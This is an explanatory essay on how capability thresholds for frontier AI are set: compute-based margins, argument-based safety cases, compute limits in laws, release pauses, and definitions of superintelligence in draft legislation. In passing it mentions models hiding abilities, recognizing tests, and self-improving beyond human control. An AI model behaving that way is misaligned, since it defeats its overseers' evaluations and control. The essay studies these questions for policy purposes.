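Under Anthropic's early policy, tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a 6-fold increase in effective computing power short of the dangerous level. If effective computing power grew 9-fold a year, this safety margin would give almost ten months of warning, and at 81-fold growth about five. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to provide this margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It had used observations and rough predictions instead. A margin in computing power is only useful if someone knows how quickly the dangerous ability grows as computing power increases. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests, which are meant to warn before a model can reach a critical level, depend on similar knowledge.

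In August, OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical level. This makes sense when missing a danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. If an attack would do 100 times as much harm as the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent it, they are worth having whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. But as models improve, companies will be less able to rule out dangerous capabilities. If the rule ends up applying to every new model, it will no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones. Safeguards also burden honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's might slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

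Anthropic's policy now asks for an argument instead of a fixed test. Once a model meets a threshold, its developer should argue strongly that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it chose this approach because it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. The argument can combine test results with facts about safeguards and monitoring. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its case about misaligned models from a series of claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the case could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes.

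Setting out the steps of an argument lets reviewers criticize its reasoning in a way they can't criticize a test score. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. But there is no pass mark for deciding whether an argument is adequate. Anthropic concedes that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate, though for now it mostly decides for itself.

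Lawmakers have often preferred to set thresholds by the computing power used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models above 10²⁶. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, without a theory of intelligence or a human baseline. But the number is a poor measure of ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, then two years after a model is trained with 10²⁶ operations, an equally capable one will need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below California's threshold. Training totals also leave out the computing power a model uses to reason when it answers, which can greatly improve its performance. Computing power is more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding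 which are dangerous.

A trigger can also depend on effects in the world, as the conditions about faster progress do. These conditions measure real research directly, so they don't depend on a benchmark resembling it. The drawback is that a developer may notice the effects late. Zinner reports that Anthropic first warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later added that this had already happened. A delay of a few months may be tolerable when the effect builds up gradually, but not for a weapon, where the first observed effect could be the catastrophe.

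*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people. Regulators would need a way to measure speed, so they would face the same questions about units and baselines that divided METR, Anthropic and Cotra, and they would have to enforce their answers on companies that wanted different ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has meanwhile paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up. A company can start a pause without measuring anything, but it will need some evidence to decide when to end it.

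### Superintelligence in draft laws

A few proposals do try to define superintelligence. In September 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals in open-ended environments, can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and might be able to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system also counts if it could easily be modified to have all three characteristics.

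The condition about human performance is weaker than any definition by Good or Bostrom, because a system only has to match people, and only in most domains. It doesn't specify which people or which domains, so a court might find that current systems already qualify under one list of tasks but not under a list with more physical or social tasks. The clause about easy modification sensibly makes elicitation part of the definition, but it also means a developer can never show that a system falls outside the definition just by testing the system as it is. The clause about self-improvement has so many qualifications that it would be hard to say what evidence could show that a system doesn't meet it.

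A regulator could make the definition usable by publishing a list of tasks, a human baseline and a pass mark. This would be an operational definition, so anyone could check the result, but developers might train their systems for the test. The bill already determines which systems to test without these details, because it covers those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

A draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, sets a much higher standard. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far above human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition describes what the researchers fear and doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. But nobody could safely confirm that an AI meets it by having the AI demonstrate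 this ability, and ruling the ability out would mean generalizing from failures at much smaller tasks.

The draft avoids this problem by banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level in the Senate bill. Inspectors would count chips and computing time without having to decide whether a particular system was superintelligent. The ban would also cover many systems that could not destroy anything. Its supporters accept this because they don't think anyone can yet tell in advance which systems are dangerous.
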